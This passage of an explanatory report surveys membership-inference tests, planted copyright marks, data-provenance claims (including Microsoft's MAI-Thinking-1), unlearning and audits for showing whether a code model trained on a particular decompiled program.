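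A low loss doesn't prove membership, because simple code has a low loss whether or not the model has trained on it. Two other scores try to correct for this:

- **Min-K%** averages only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. In the ten-token line, only the two unusual names count, and their average loss falls from 3.00 to 1.61.
- **Comparison with a reference model** subtracts the loss that another model gives the same text. If a line is easy for both models, the difference is small.

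All three scores require the probability of each token in a text that the auditor supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with public weights, but commercial services often provide them only for the model's own answers, or not at all. The reference comparison also needs a second model, ideally a similar one that was not trained on the file.

Researchers usually summarise a test's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen member a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer also needs to know the false positive rate, the share of non-members that the test flags as members.

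### Results on pre-training data

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods on eight code models with 1.1 to 33 billion parameters. They collected 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from public datasets used to train some of the models, and the other half from popular GitHub projects and changes dated after January 1, 2024, when all the models' training data had been collected. These are some of the average results for Python:

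| Method | AUC | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| Min-20% | 0.604 | 9.9% |
| Reference model | 0.583 | 14.0% |
| ReCaLL | 0.796 | 28.1% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the loss test misses almost nine in ten members. Min-K% does no better, probably because the first appearance of a variable name is hard to predict in any code. Those names fill the list of least likely tokens for members and non-members alike. Much of the rest of a program is too predictable to distinguish them. In Python, for example, `in` nearly always follows `for` and a variable name, so its probability is weak evidence of membership. For this reason, *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues) proposes SynPrune, a test that accounts for syntax.

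ReCaLL puts several files known not to be in the training set (non-members) in front of the file being tested and measures how much that file's loss changes. Its better results may come partly from the files' dates. The non-members placed in front came from the same recent projects as the non-members being tested, so they shared some wording, which would make the tested ones easier to predict. ReCaLL did almost as well with examples from different repositories, but those were recent too.

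The results also varied with language and length. On StarCoder2-7B, the loss test's AUC was 0.660 for Java but only 0.541 for C++, the closest of the three languages to typical decompiler output. Python functions of about 150 tokens were harder to classify than those of about 250, but classification did not improve steadily with length.

Some of the membership labels are uncertain. Public documentation doesn't establish that the functions labeled as members were in the CodeLlama models' training data, and a function committed in 2024 may be a near-copy of an older one.

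### Higher scores after fine-tuning

Much better results are possible when a model has trained repeatedly on a small dataset. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, built a test called AdvPrompt-MIA that works as follows:

1. Give the model the opening of a function and record how it continues.
2. Make 11 altered versions of the opening that do the same thing, for instance by renaming a variable or adding a loop that never runs.
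3. Have the model continue each version, and measure how close each answer is to the real code and how confident the model was.
4. Feed these measurements to a small neural network trained to tell members from non-members.

The test relies on a model's answers changing less if it has memorised the function. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 7B (trained the finished model further) on solutions to programming problems. In the larger of two datasets, their test identified 90% of the solutions used in the fine-tuning, with a false positive rate of 14% and an AUC of 0.95.

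These figures don't apply to pre-training. The model went through the solutions five times, whereas a model typically sees a pre-training file about once, among billions of others. The tester also already knew 20% of the members, and the AUC fell to 0.79 when the tester knew only 5%. Li and colleagues applied the same method to pre-training data and got an average AUC of 0.565.

### Rewritten code

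The version of a program that a model trained on may look quite different from the one its owner has. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*. They used 23 rules, taken from earlier research, for rewriting Java code without changing what it does, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They fine-tuned eight models on the rewritten code, then tested for membership using the original code, as an owner would.

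Renaming variables to random strings usually hid the training data best. In the worst case, it reduced the loss test's AUC from 0.954 to 0.852 for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. No single rule lowered the models' accuracy at completing code by more than 1.5 percentage points, so a developer could disguise code this way and lose little of its value for training.

Applying all the rules together often lowered the AUC less than renaming alone did. The DeepSeek model's AUC fell only to 0.926 under the combination, and Yang and colleagues don't establish why. For three of the eight models, however, the combination lowered the AUC more than any single rule did.

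An AUC of 0.852 may seem encouraging for owners of decompiled programs, since renaming is the most obvious change that decompilation makes. But the models in this study had trained on about 13,000 files, two to five times over. After pre-training the signal is weaker to begin with, and changes to the code can erase it. Li and colleagues rewrote the members before testing StarCoder2-7B, while leaving the non-members alone:

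| Version of the members | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.608 |
| Variables renamed with synonyms | 0.548 |
| 10% of lines rewritten | 0.517 |
| Renamed, and 20% of lines rewritten | 0.466 |

The last figure is below 0.5 because the rewritten members looked less like training data than code outside the training set did. Decompilation usually changes code more than this rewriting did, as the raw and tidied versions of `late_fee` show.

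Part of the drop comes from comparing altered members with unaltered non-members. When Li and colleagues renamed the variables in both groups, the AUC stayed near 0.6. This is another reason to run the controls through the same decompiler and clean-up as the suspect code.

Tidying the code before testing it also helps. Li and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite each function in a conventional style, which took less than a second per function. This raised the loss test's average AUC across three models from 0.449 to 0.573 on the most heavily altered code. The same step made ReCaLL worse on unaltered code, so an auditor should check whether it helps on known examples. None of these experiments used decompiler output, so it is still unknown how much of the signal would survive real decompilation.

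### A test of GPT-5

There is little evidence on commercial models because their training data is secret. Maity, Belbachir and colleagues (2026) tried Min-K% on several of these models in *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education*. They assumed that the models had trained on Python answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, and used those answers as members. For GPT-5, the AUC was 0.566, and the test caught 10.1% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The AUC was 0.713 for DistilGPT-2, a small model with public weights.

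The GPT-5 result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Maity and colleagues used about 200 samples of each kind for the commercial models and kept 70% for the evaluation, so the margin of error on the AUC is about 0.07 either way. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply that the test labelled almost every sample as part of the training set.

The non-members are a bigger problem. A program made them by altering the members. It added redundant or deliberately broken logic to 40%, rewrote 25% in the style of another language, and turned a few into something else, such as a database query. A test could distinguish many of these from real answers just because they are odd.

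Maity and colleagues also used the method to identify AI-written code in the work of five student groups, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.64. That is a different task from detecting training data, because a model can write code it was never trained on.

### Dates and style

A useless membership test can look accurate if the samples from the training set differ in date or style from the samples outside it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe how this happened in earlier research. Several studies used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members, and reported AUCs of about 0.8. But newer text mentions new events and products, so a test can score well just by detecting the text's age. In controlled comparisons such as *Do Membership Inference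 Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), many of the same methods barely beat guessing.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of dates on code. They kept the models and the members the same and replaced the non-members with newer functions:

| Non-members from | AUC of the loss test | AUC of ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| The original test set | 0.578 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.679 |
| 2026 | 0.738 | 0.730 |

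The loss test seems to improve greatly when the comparison functions are newer, but the models contain no more information about their training data. The newer functions probably use interfaces and names that the models predict badly. An owner who compared a program from 2019 with code written in 2026 could therefore find what looks like strong evidence of training, even if the model had never trained on the program.

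### Stronger tests

To check whether simple tests do badly only because they are simple, Hayes and colleagues tried LiRA, a method that needs much more computation. LiRA trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so about half of the models have trained on any given text. It then checks whether the loss of the model under investigation on that text is closer to the losses of the models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

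Researchers trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to study LiRA, a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. They used 128 reference models for each test. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so membership inference can work on language models. But when each model had gone through its training data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the largest model it was 0.553.

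Repetition made training data easier to detect, just as it makes data easier to extract. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Text that a model saw late in training was also easier to detect. Code used in midtraining might therefore be easier to detect than code from early pre-training, though the experiment didn't include midtraining. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so this method might still detect a file even if attempts to make the model reproduce it fail.

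Nobody outside the developer could run LiRA on a frontier model. Training even one comparable reference model would usually cost too much, and an outside auditor would also need the developer's data and training method.

### The missing control

A more basic problem, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), is that the owner can't measure how often the test would flag `fees.c` if the model had not trained on it. To accuse a developer of training on the file, the owner has to show that this rate is low. Measuring it would mean training the same model many times without the file and counting how often the test flagged the file, but the owner can't retrain the model.

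Researchers usually run the test on control files instead, but the results may not apply to `fees.c`. That file might contain a fee calculation so conventional that any code model would predict it well. The test could then wrongly flag `fees.c` every time, even if it flagged none of 1,000 control files.

Better controls only partly solve this. Newer files differ in date from the files being tested. An owner can select controls to remove such differences, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the test is then weak and rarely usable. They also reject using unpublished work by the same author as a control, because publishing something changes what other people write. For example, if the decompiled billing program had attracted blog posts and forum questions, a model could have learned its fee rules from those without training on `fees.c`, but there would be no such posts about functions the company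 never released.

This also weakens the case for using unreleased functions as controls in an extraction test. But Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. A slightly lower loss has many more possible explanations besides training on the code.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a member of the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, which would let a developer challenge an auditor's evidence in court. An owner could reasonably count another upload of the same decompiled code as a member, but not an independent rewrite that implements the same rules. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who tampers with the training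 data can make the tests unreliable even if texts with a similar meaning count as members.

Zhang and colleagues are right that a membership score alone can't prove an ordinary file was in the training set. The file's owner can't state a reliable false positive rate, so a developer could reasonably reject the accusation. The score can still help decide where to look. An auditor with access to the training set could score 10,000 programs, search the data for the 100 most suspicious, and confirm or dismiss each one.

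### The probability after a positive result

The probability that a flagged file was in the training set depends on the prior (the probability before the test) as well as the test's true and false positive rates. Suppose a test flags 20% of files that were in the training set and 1% of files that weren't, which is better than the loss test did on pre-training data. An auditor applies it to 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the training set, so the prior is 1%. The test flags 20 of those 100 files and 99 of the other 9,900. Only 20 of the 119 flagged files, about 17%, were in the training set.

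If 1,000 of the 10,000 files (10%) were members, the test would correctly flag 200 and wrongly flag 90, so about 69% of the flagged files would be members. In general:

```
P(member | flagged) = prior × caught / (prior × caught + (1 - prior) × false positive rate)
```

Here `caught` is the share of members that the test flags. The table applies the formula to some of the published results, assuming their reported false positive rates are accurate.

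| Test | Members caught | False positive rate | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 1% | 17% | 69% |
| Loss, pre-training (Li and colleagues) | 10.6% | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| ReCaLL, pre-training (Li and colleagues) | 28.1% | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA, after fine-tuning (Jiang and colleagues) | 90% | 14% | 6% | 42% |

AdvPrompt-MIA has by far the highest AUC, but a positive result from it is weaker evidence than one in the invented example, because it flags 14% of non-members. For an accusation, a low false positive rate matters more than catching most members.

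The prior is usually a judgement. It might be well above 10% for a decompiled game that had been on GitHub for five years, and far below 1% for a private program with no known leak. A negative result lowers the probability very little. In the invented example, a file with a prior of 10% still has an 8% chance of having been in the training set if the test doesn't flag it.

### Pooling many files

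A program contains many functions, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 functions from the billing program with the loss test. If the model never trained on them, the test should flag about 50 by mistake, and the number would rarely fall outside 36 to 64 by chance. If the model trained on all of them, the test should flag about 106. A count that high would be very strong evidence of training, even though the result for any single function provides almost no evidence.

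This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but functions from the same program share an author, a style and a subject. If the flags for any two functions had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,000 functions would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and a count of 106 would no longer be unusual.

Pooling can't correct an error that affects every function in the same direction. If the company writes very conventional code, the test's real false positive rate for its functions might be 10% instead of 5%. The test would then flag about 100 of 1,000 functions even if the model had never trained on any of them. Testing more functions would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. A difference in date or open-source libraries included in the program can have the same effect.

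The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) lists work on tests for whole datasets, which pool evidence in this way. These tests reduce random error but still need a fair control.

### Planted marks

An owner can create a fair control by planting a random mark in a program before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. For the billing program, the steps could be:

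1. Write a list of 1,000 possible strings and have a computer pick one at random.
2. Put that string in the program, and keep the other 999 unused.
3. Deposit a dated record of the list, the choice and the planned test with someone independent.
4. After a new model comes out, calculate its loss on each of the 1,000 strings in the same surrounding code.
5. Rank the strings from lowest loss to highest.

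If the model has had no contact with the mark, directly or through other texts, it can't favour the chosen string except by luck. Exactly one string comes first, barring ties, and the computer was equally likely to have picked any of them. The chance that the planted string comes first is therefore 1 in 1,000. The chance that it is among the first `k` of `n` strings is at most:

```
false positive rate = k / n
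```

This holds even if the model predicts some strings much better than others, because the planted string was chosen at random. The owner doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about its training data. The 999 unused strings differ from the planted one only in that nobody released them, so differences in date or style can't explain the result.

First place is strong evidence that a model trained on the mark, because an unseen mark would come first only 0.1% of the time. If the prior probability of training is 1% and the mark would come first in 20% of models that trained on it, a first place raises the probability to about 67%, not 99.9%. An owner who tries 10 models with five prompts each has up to a 5% chance of seeing at least one first place by luck, so the deposited record should describe the test as well as the mark.

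The owner can safely pool results from several marks if they chose each one separately at random. Suppose the program contains 20 marks, each chosen from its own list. If none of them affected the model, each would have an even chance of landing in the top half of its list, and at least 17 would do so only about 0.13% of the time. This test can detect a weak preference for the planted strings even if none of them ranks first in its list.

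Ranking the strings still requires their token probabilities. If a service doesn't provide these, the owner needs the developer's cooperation or has to get the model to output the mark.

### Experiments with traps and watermarks

Researchers call such marks copyright traps or data watermarks. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* explains that researchers proposed traps because models don't memorise enough of most documents for ordinary membership tests to work. The experiments show that a mark has to appear many times.

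*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) inserted invented passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that included those books. Medium-length passages went undetected even when repeated 100 times. Longer passages repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75.

*Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024) tested for hashes that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Hashes look random, so the researchers could generate others for comparison. They could reliably detect hashes that appeared at least 90 times in the training data. They also found that watermarks get harder to detect as the dataset grows, but that a larger model can make up for this.

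These numbers suggest that a program would be hard to detect if one customer decompiled it and uploaded it once. An owner can improve the chance of detection by repeating a mark throughout the program, but both experiments used ordinary text, and neither put the marks through a compiler.

### Marks that survive compilation

A mark can reveal training on decompiled code only if it survives compilation, which rules out comments, most local names and most marks based on style. *CodeMark* (2023), for example, marks a code dataset by choosing between equivalent ways of writing a statement, but `x += 1` and `x = x + 1` normally compile to the same instructions.

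| Place for the mark | Survives compilation? | What a detected mark would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | No | Leaked source |
| Name of a local variable | Usually not | Leaked source |
| Name of a function | Only if the vendor leaves names in the binary | Leaked source or decompiled code |
| Message that users see or that goes into a log | Yes | Leaked source, decompiled code or a log that a customer posted |
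| Text that the program uses but never displays | Yes | Leaked source or decompiled code |
| Unusual number | Usually, though it may appear in hexadecimal | Leaked source or decompiled code |

The best place for a mark is probably text that the program uses internally, such as the name of a setting it looks up. The program must use the text, because a compiler may delete text that nothing refers to. Someone tidying the decompiled code is also likely to keep it, since changing it could break the program. An owner could plant a separate mark in the source comments, which compilation removes. If the internal mark ranked first and the comment mark didn't, training on decompiled code would be the more likely explanation, although the model might have failed to learn the comment.

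A model developer's filters could remove a mark made of random characters. The pipeline that Tu and colleagues describe rewrites passwords in source files, and a random string looks much like a password. A filter or a person cleaning up the code would be less likely to remove a random combination of ordinary words, such as `copper_otter_lantern`.

Duplicate removal can greatly reduce how often a model sees each mark. If 100 people upload the same decompiled program, a developer may keep only one copy. Repeating a short mark in many otherwise different files should avoid this, because near-duplicate searches compare whole files. Some developers also delete long passages that recur anywhere in the data, which would remove a long trap. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) tested a possible solution, making each copy of a trap slightly different. In a fine-tuned model, changing four tokens in each copy reduced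 the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

Programs already on sale can't get new marks, but some contain random strings that could serve the same purpose. Many Windows programs include randomly generated 128-bit identifiers for their components, and these remain in the binary. An owner can generate 999 more identifiers by the same method and rank the original among them. The test works only if the original was truly random and appears nowhere else the model might have learned it from, such as documentation or an error report a customer posted online.

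## Stating and checking a claim that a model is free of a source

Suppose the billing company asks an AI developer whether its model learned from the decompiled billing program. The developer searches its data, tests the model and finds nothing. It wants to say the model is "free of" the program, but that phrase can mean several things, and the developer has evidence for only some of them.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

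| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| We did not seek this material | Crawler instructions, purchase contracts and descriptions of training tasks | A message asking for decompiled games, or a task built on a commercial binary |
| We filtered for it | The filter's code, its results on known decompiled files, and logs of the data it processed | A dataset that skipped the filter, or a known file that passed through it |
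| A search found none | The reference files, the methods, the data covered, and the share of planted test copies found | A match that the developer left out of its report |
| The model does not reproduce it | The prompts, the number of attempts, a comparison with unseen code, and access without output filters | A long, distinctive passage from the program in the model's output |
| Nothing in the model derives from it | A complete history of every training file, including the models and suppliers behind it | Any path from the program to the training data, however indirect |

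A developer can truthfully say it didn't seek decompiled code even if its crawler collected dozens of decompiled games from GitHub. The statement may matter in court, where knowledge and intent can affect liability, but the billing company learns almost nothing about the model from it.

The claim about filtering can cover only what the filter detects. If the filter looks for names like `FUN_00401000`, the developer can say that it removed raw Ghidra output, but not that it removed decompiled code in general.

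"A search found none" can be true even if the data contains `fees.c`, because the search may have missed it. The developer should therefore publish how often its search finds copies that someone has deliberately hidden in the data as a test.

The claim that the model doesn't reproduce the program needs different evidence, because a search of the training data that finds nothing may have missed a renamed copy that the model memorised. A test in which the model fails to reproduce the program also doesn't show that the program was absent from the training data, since OLMo 3 failed to reproduce most of the functions it had trained on.

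No frontier developer could currently support a claim that nothing in its model derives from a particular program that has circulated in public. The developer would have to rule out Python translations, exercises written by a model that had the code in its prompt, and copies whose provenance was lost years ago. It would also have to define "derives". The definition should cover a line-by-line translation, but probably not a forum post that explains the billing program's late fees.

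### What a random sample can show

Nobody can read a billion files, so a developer might check a random sample for decompiled code. If a share `p` of all the files is decompiled, the chance that `n` randomly chosen files include none is:

```
P(none found) = (1 - p)^n
```

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by `n`. If the developer checks 10,000 files and finds no decompiled code, the true share could still be 0.03%. That is 300,000 files in a billion, enough for 600 programs of 500 files each. This is an upper limit, so the true share could also be zero.

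| Files checked, none decompiled | Share not ruled out | Number in one billion files |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 500 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | about 28 |

The developer would have to check 95% of the whole set to be 95% sure of catching a single file. Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for one program, though it works well for learning whether decompiled code is common.

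The limits in the table also depend on the reviewer recognising decompiled code every time. If the reviewer spots only one decompiled file in five, the limit for a sample of 10,000 files rises from 300,000 to 1.5 million. The developer can measure the reviewer's detection rate by mixing known decompiled files into the sample without telling the reviewer which they are.

A random sample of stored files can also misrepresent what the model trained on, because developers repeat some data and leave much of the rest unused. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a training run that went through the maths text 5.28 times on average but used only about half of the general web text. Sampling from the training batches avoids this problem.

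### Uncertainty from suppliers and earlier models

Suppose a developer buys code from ten suppliers and is 95% sure that each delivery is free of the billing program. If errors about different deliveries are independent, the developer can be only about 60% sure that all ten are free of it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A supplier's promise may give the developer someone to sue, but it doesn't change what the code contains.

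Training data written by other models adds to the uncertainty. If an older model wrote exercises for a new one, the developer can't say that nothing in the new model derives from the billing program unless it can say the same about the older model and the prompts used to generate the exercises. The older model may also have been trained on text from a still older one, perhaps another company's.

The risk is much smaller for the claim about reproducing the program. A new model is unlikely to learn `late_fee` word for word through two generations of synthetic exercises, unless someone put the code in a prompt. A developer with a long chain of earlier models can make the weaker claim with some confidence but should not make the stronger one.

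### Microsoft's claims about MAI-Thinking-1

A developer can shorten the chain by avoiding distillation (training one model on the output of another) from other companies' models. Microsoft announced a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, on June 2, 2026, and wrote in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) that it had trained the model "with zero distillation on enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) reported that the model was trained "only on commercially licensed data", in contrast to the usual "publicly available" data.

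That version was wrong, and an outsider could show it using only Microsoft's own technical report. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wondered whether Microsoft had made the first useful coding models that hadn't trained on an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the report, he concluded that it had not. Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after its first filters, before removing duplicates and low-quality text.

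Microsoft's wording changed over the summer. Suleyman's launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), said that all seven new models used "zero distillation" and that "We train from scratch." A version marked as updated on June 8 dropped the first statement and narrowed the second to "our reasoning models", without giving a reason for either change. Both versions said that the company doesn't distil from other labs and that its datasets are "appropriately licensed". By August 12, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) described the data as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and didn't mention licences.

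"Clean" and "enterprise-grade" are nearly impossible to refute because they have no agreed meaning. "Traceable" is better because someone could give Microsoft a file and ask where it came from, although only Microsoft could do the tracing.

The technical report is much more specific, but some of its terms are easy to misread. Microsoft AI says it used no "open source training datasets" in pre-training. The phrase seems to mean datasets that others prepared for training, because most of the code came from public GitHub repositories. Code made up 54.6% of the 30 trillion pre-training tokens. Microsoft answers "yes" to using public datasets in its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which EU law required it to publish, and names GitHub's public repositories, Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

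In the report, "decontamination" means removing benchmark questions and problems that Microsoft uses elsewhere in training, so that the model doesn't see the answers in advance. The term could also mislead someone worried about stolen code, because the process doesn't check who owns the code.

Microsoft AI's statements about other models' output are fairly well supported. The company says it used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. It did use Alibaba's Qwen models to find near-duplicates and score web pages about code, so another company's models helped choose the text without writing any of it. For post-training, Microsoft says its internal models wrote the synthetic text.

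None of this keeps out AI-written code that GitHub users uploaded. The GitHub data runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants, and the report's list of GitHub filters includes no test for AI-written code. So MAI-Thinking-1 probably learned from some output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though Microsoft didn't distil from them.

### Could MAI-Thinking-1 contain decompiled code?

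Microsoft has not claimed that MAI-Thinking-1 is free of decompiled software, and the technical report would give little support for such a claim. The GitHub filters remove build folders, binaries, data dumps, files with very long lines and files of more than 30,000 characters. They identify generated code by its file path. The report lists no check for licences or decompiler output. The length limit would catch a program exported from Ghidra as one large file, but a volunteer decompilation project usually splits its code into many smaller files.

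The training data could also include deleted files. Besides current files, Microsoft AI collected up to 10,000 recent commits from each repository and trained the model on the changes in them. If the customer had uploaded `fees.c` in one commit and deleted it in the next, the model could still have been trained on its code. When a commit edited an existing file, Microsoft AI gave the model the old version as context but did not train it to predict that version.

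Decompiled code could also have entered the training data through user conversations. Microsoft used conversations from consumer Copilot users who hadn't opted out as prompts and context in post-training. It removed records of tool use, which would exclude much of the work of agents that run a decompiler, but a user could still have pasted a decompiled function into the chat.

An outsider could list the decompilation projects that were on GitHub before June 2025 and test whether the model reproduces names that only those projects' volunteers used. The model has been in public preview since August, so this doesn't require Microsoft's permission. A good match would contradict the "appropriately licensed" claim, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence for it.

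The outsider would also need to know which version to test. The EU summary gives June 2 as the release date but says Microsoft collected some of the training data as late as July. Microsoft may have trained the model further before the August preview, in which case the June report doesn't fully describe the model customers now use. The AI Accountability Lab has not yet graded this summary, but it gave Microsoft's related coding model, MAI Code 1 Flash, a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

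### Open data and certification

Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers list their main datasets, allows a much better check. If the Swiss National AI Institute said it had searched the data for the billing program and found nothing, the billing company could repeat the search with its own methods, though it would still have to trust that the list is complete.

Certification requires the public to trust a reviewer. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies companies and models whose training data meets the rules in its *Licensed Model Certification*. Each item of data must be covered by a contract with someone who holds the necessary rights, have a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. The developer must also investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used in each training run.

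The scheme deals with inherited uncertainty better than Microsoft's wording does. Any outside model that a certified product uses must meet the same rules, and so must any model that generated synthetic data for it. MAI-Thinking-1 would probably not qualify, because the owners of most web pages never agreed to a contract or chose an open licence.

Fairly Trained reviews a written submission and can ask for more information, but it doesn't list a search of the training data among its steps. Its annual fee runs from $500 to $6,000 depending on the company's revenue, which wouldn't pay for a search of billions of files. `open-billing`, with its false MIT licence, could therefore get into a certified model unless the developer had asked who wrote the code. This makes the certificate weak evidence about any one file, though it is still decent evidence about the developer's conduct.

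A buyer also has to check which models the certificate covers. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* points out that one AI product may combine several models trained on different data. A company can get a certificate for just one of them.

### What a developer can do after finding the program

Suppose the search does find `fees.c`, and the developer wants to remove its effect on the model. It has four main options.

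The most reliable way to get a model free of a source is to delete every copy of the source from the data and train a new model from scratch. This is expensive. Pre-training the base of MAI-Thinking-1 probably took about three weeks on 8,192 processors, since Microsoft AI reports that delays and failures took 51 hours, about 10% of the time. The developer would also have to repeat all the later stages, because they build on pre-training.

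If the code entered training late, the developer can return to a version of the model saved before then. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models from the same base, one for science, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. If the code were only in the agentic coding tasks, Microsoft could retrain that specialist without it and combine the three again. This wouldn't help with code from pre-training, which all three specialists share.

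*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a training method that lets a developer replace one part of a model without retraining the rest. The developer splits the data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. If `fees.c` is in one of ten equal portions, only the model trained on that portion needs retraining, which takes about a tenth of the computation. But near-duplicates of the file could be in several portions. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which would be a serious handicap for a frontier model.

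Unlearning changes the finished model directly. One version records how each batch of data changed the parameters during training and later subtracts the changes from the unwanted batches. Others train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers. These methods cost far less than retraining, but the information often stays in the model:

- In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they had not seen again.
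- *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) stored the parameters of unlearned models less precisely, as companies often do to save memory. The models had kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. After this compression they showed 83% of it.

Both studies are two years old and neither tested decompiled code, so newer methods may do better. Still, they suggest that the developer could test the unlearned model by retraining it on half of the billing program's functions and checking whether it then completes the other half better than a model that never saw the program.

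Successful unlearning is hard to define. The usual standard is a model retrained without the data, but a developer with such a model wouldn't need to unlearn anything. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore proposes judging unlearning by the model's outputs, which an auditor can inspect. This test is practical, but its results depend on the prompts. The compressed models above might have passed it before compression.

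Blocking is the easiest option. A filter compares the model's answers with the billing program and stops any that match. This can protect the owner quickly while the developer decides what else to do. But it doesn't change what the model learned, and a filter for exact matches would let through a copy with renamed variables. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a filter that blocked every word-for-word match and reports that simple changes of style in the prompt could get around it.

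The developer's claim should match the remedy. If it retrains the model on searched data, it can again say that a search found no decompiled proprietary software. If it only adds a filter to block the program from the model's output, it can say only that its product is designed not to output the program. The filter does not protect anyone who runs the model without it.

### Inspection by auditors and courts

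So far, the billing company has had to take the developer's word for most of this. An auditor with access to the training data could check the search directly, and a court can order access if the developer refuses.

The *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI shows how difficult it can be to search another company's training data. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search the data on virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folders and file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account of the cause.

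An inspector should therefore keep a separate record of every search and result. The bigger problem is that the developer may not load all of its training data onto the machine. If it trained on 41 datasets and loaded only 40, even a perfect search would not cover the 41st.

A signed log can reveal whether a developer has changed its list of training files. Before training, the developer lists the hashes of all its files, computes one hash for the whole list, and deposits a signed and dated copy of that hash with someone independent. If it later removes `fees.c` from the list, the overall hash no longer matches. If the hashes are stored in a sorted tree, the developer can also prove that a particular hash is missing by showing the two neighbours it would fall between, without revealing the rest of the list.

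*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) applies cryptography to deletion requests. The developer proves both that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted item is absent from the new training set. The paper tests this method on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks, all much simpler than a frontier model. A proof that one item is absent also does not rule out altered copies, which have different hashes.

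A signed log shows that the list of training data hasn't changed since the developer signed it, but not that the developer trained only on the data listed.

### Why the weights cannot show that data was not used

Thudi and colleagues showed that an auditor can't determine whether a model was trained on a particular source by examining its finished parameters, also called weights. In each training step, the software averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples. Different batches can give almost exactly the same average, so different datasets can lead to the same weights.

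This lets a developer forge a training log. It could train on `fees.c` in one step, search its other data for files that would have had nearly the same effect on that step, and list those files in the log instead. An auditor who repeated the step from the false log would get the expected result, within the small error that normal differences between computers produce. Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets. They concluded that the only auditable claim a developer can make is about the procedure it followed.

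Extracting a program's code from a model can show that the model trained on some copy of the program, but no test of the weights can give equally good evidence that the model didn't.

### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make forgery impractical by having the developer commit to its data in advance:

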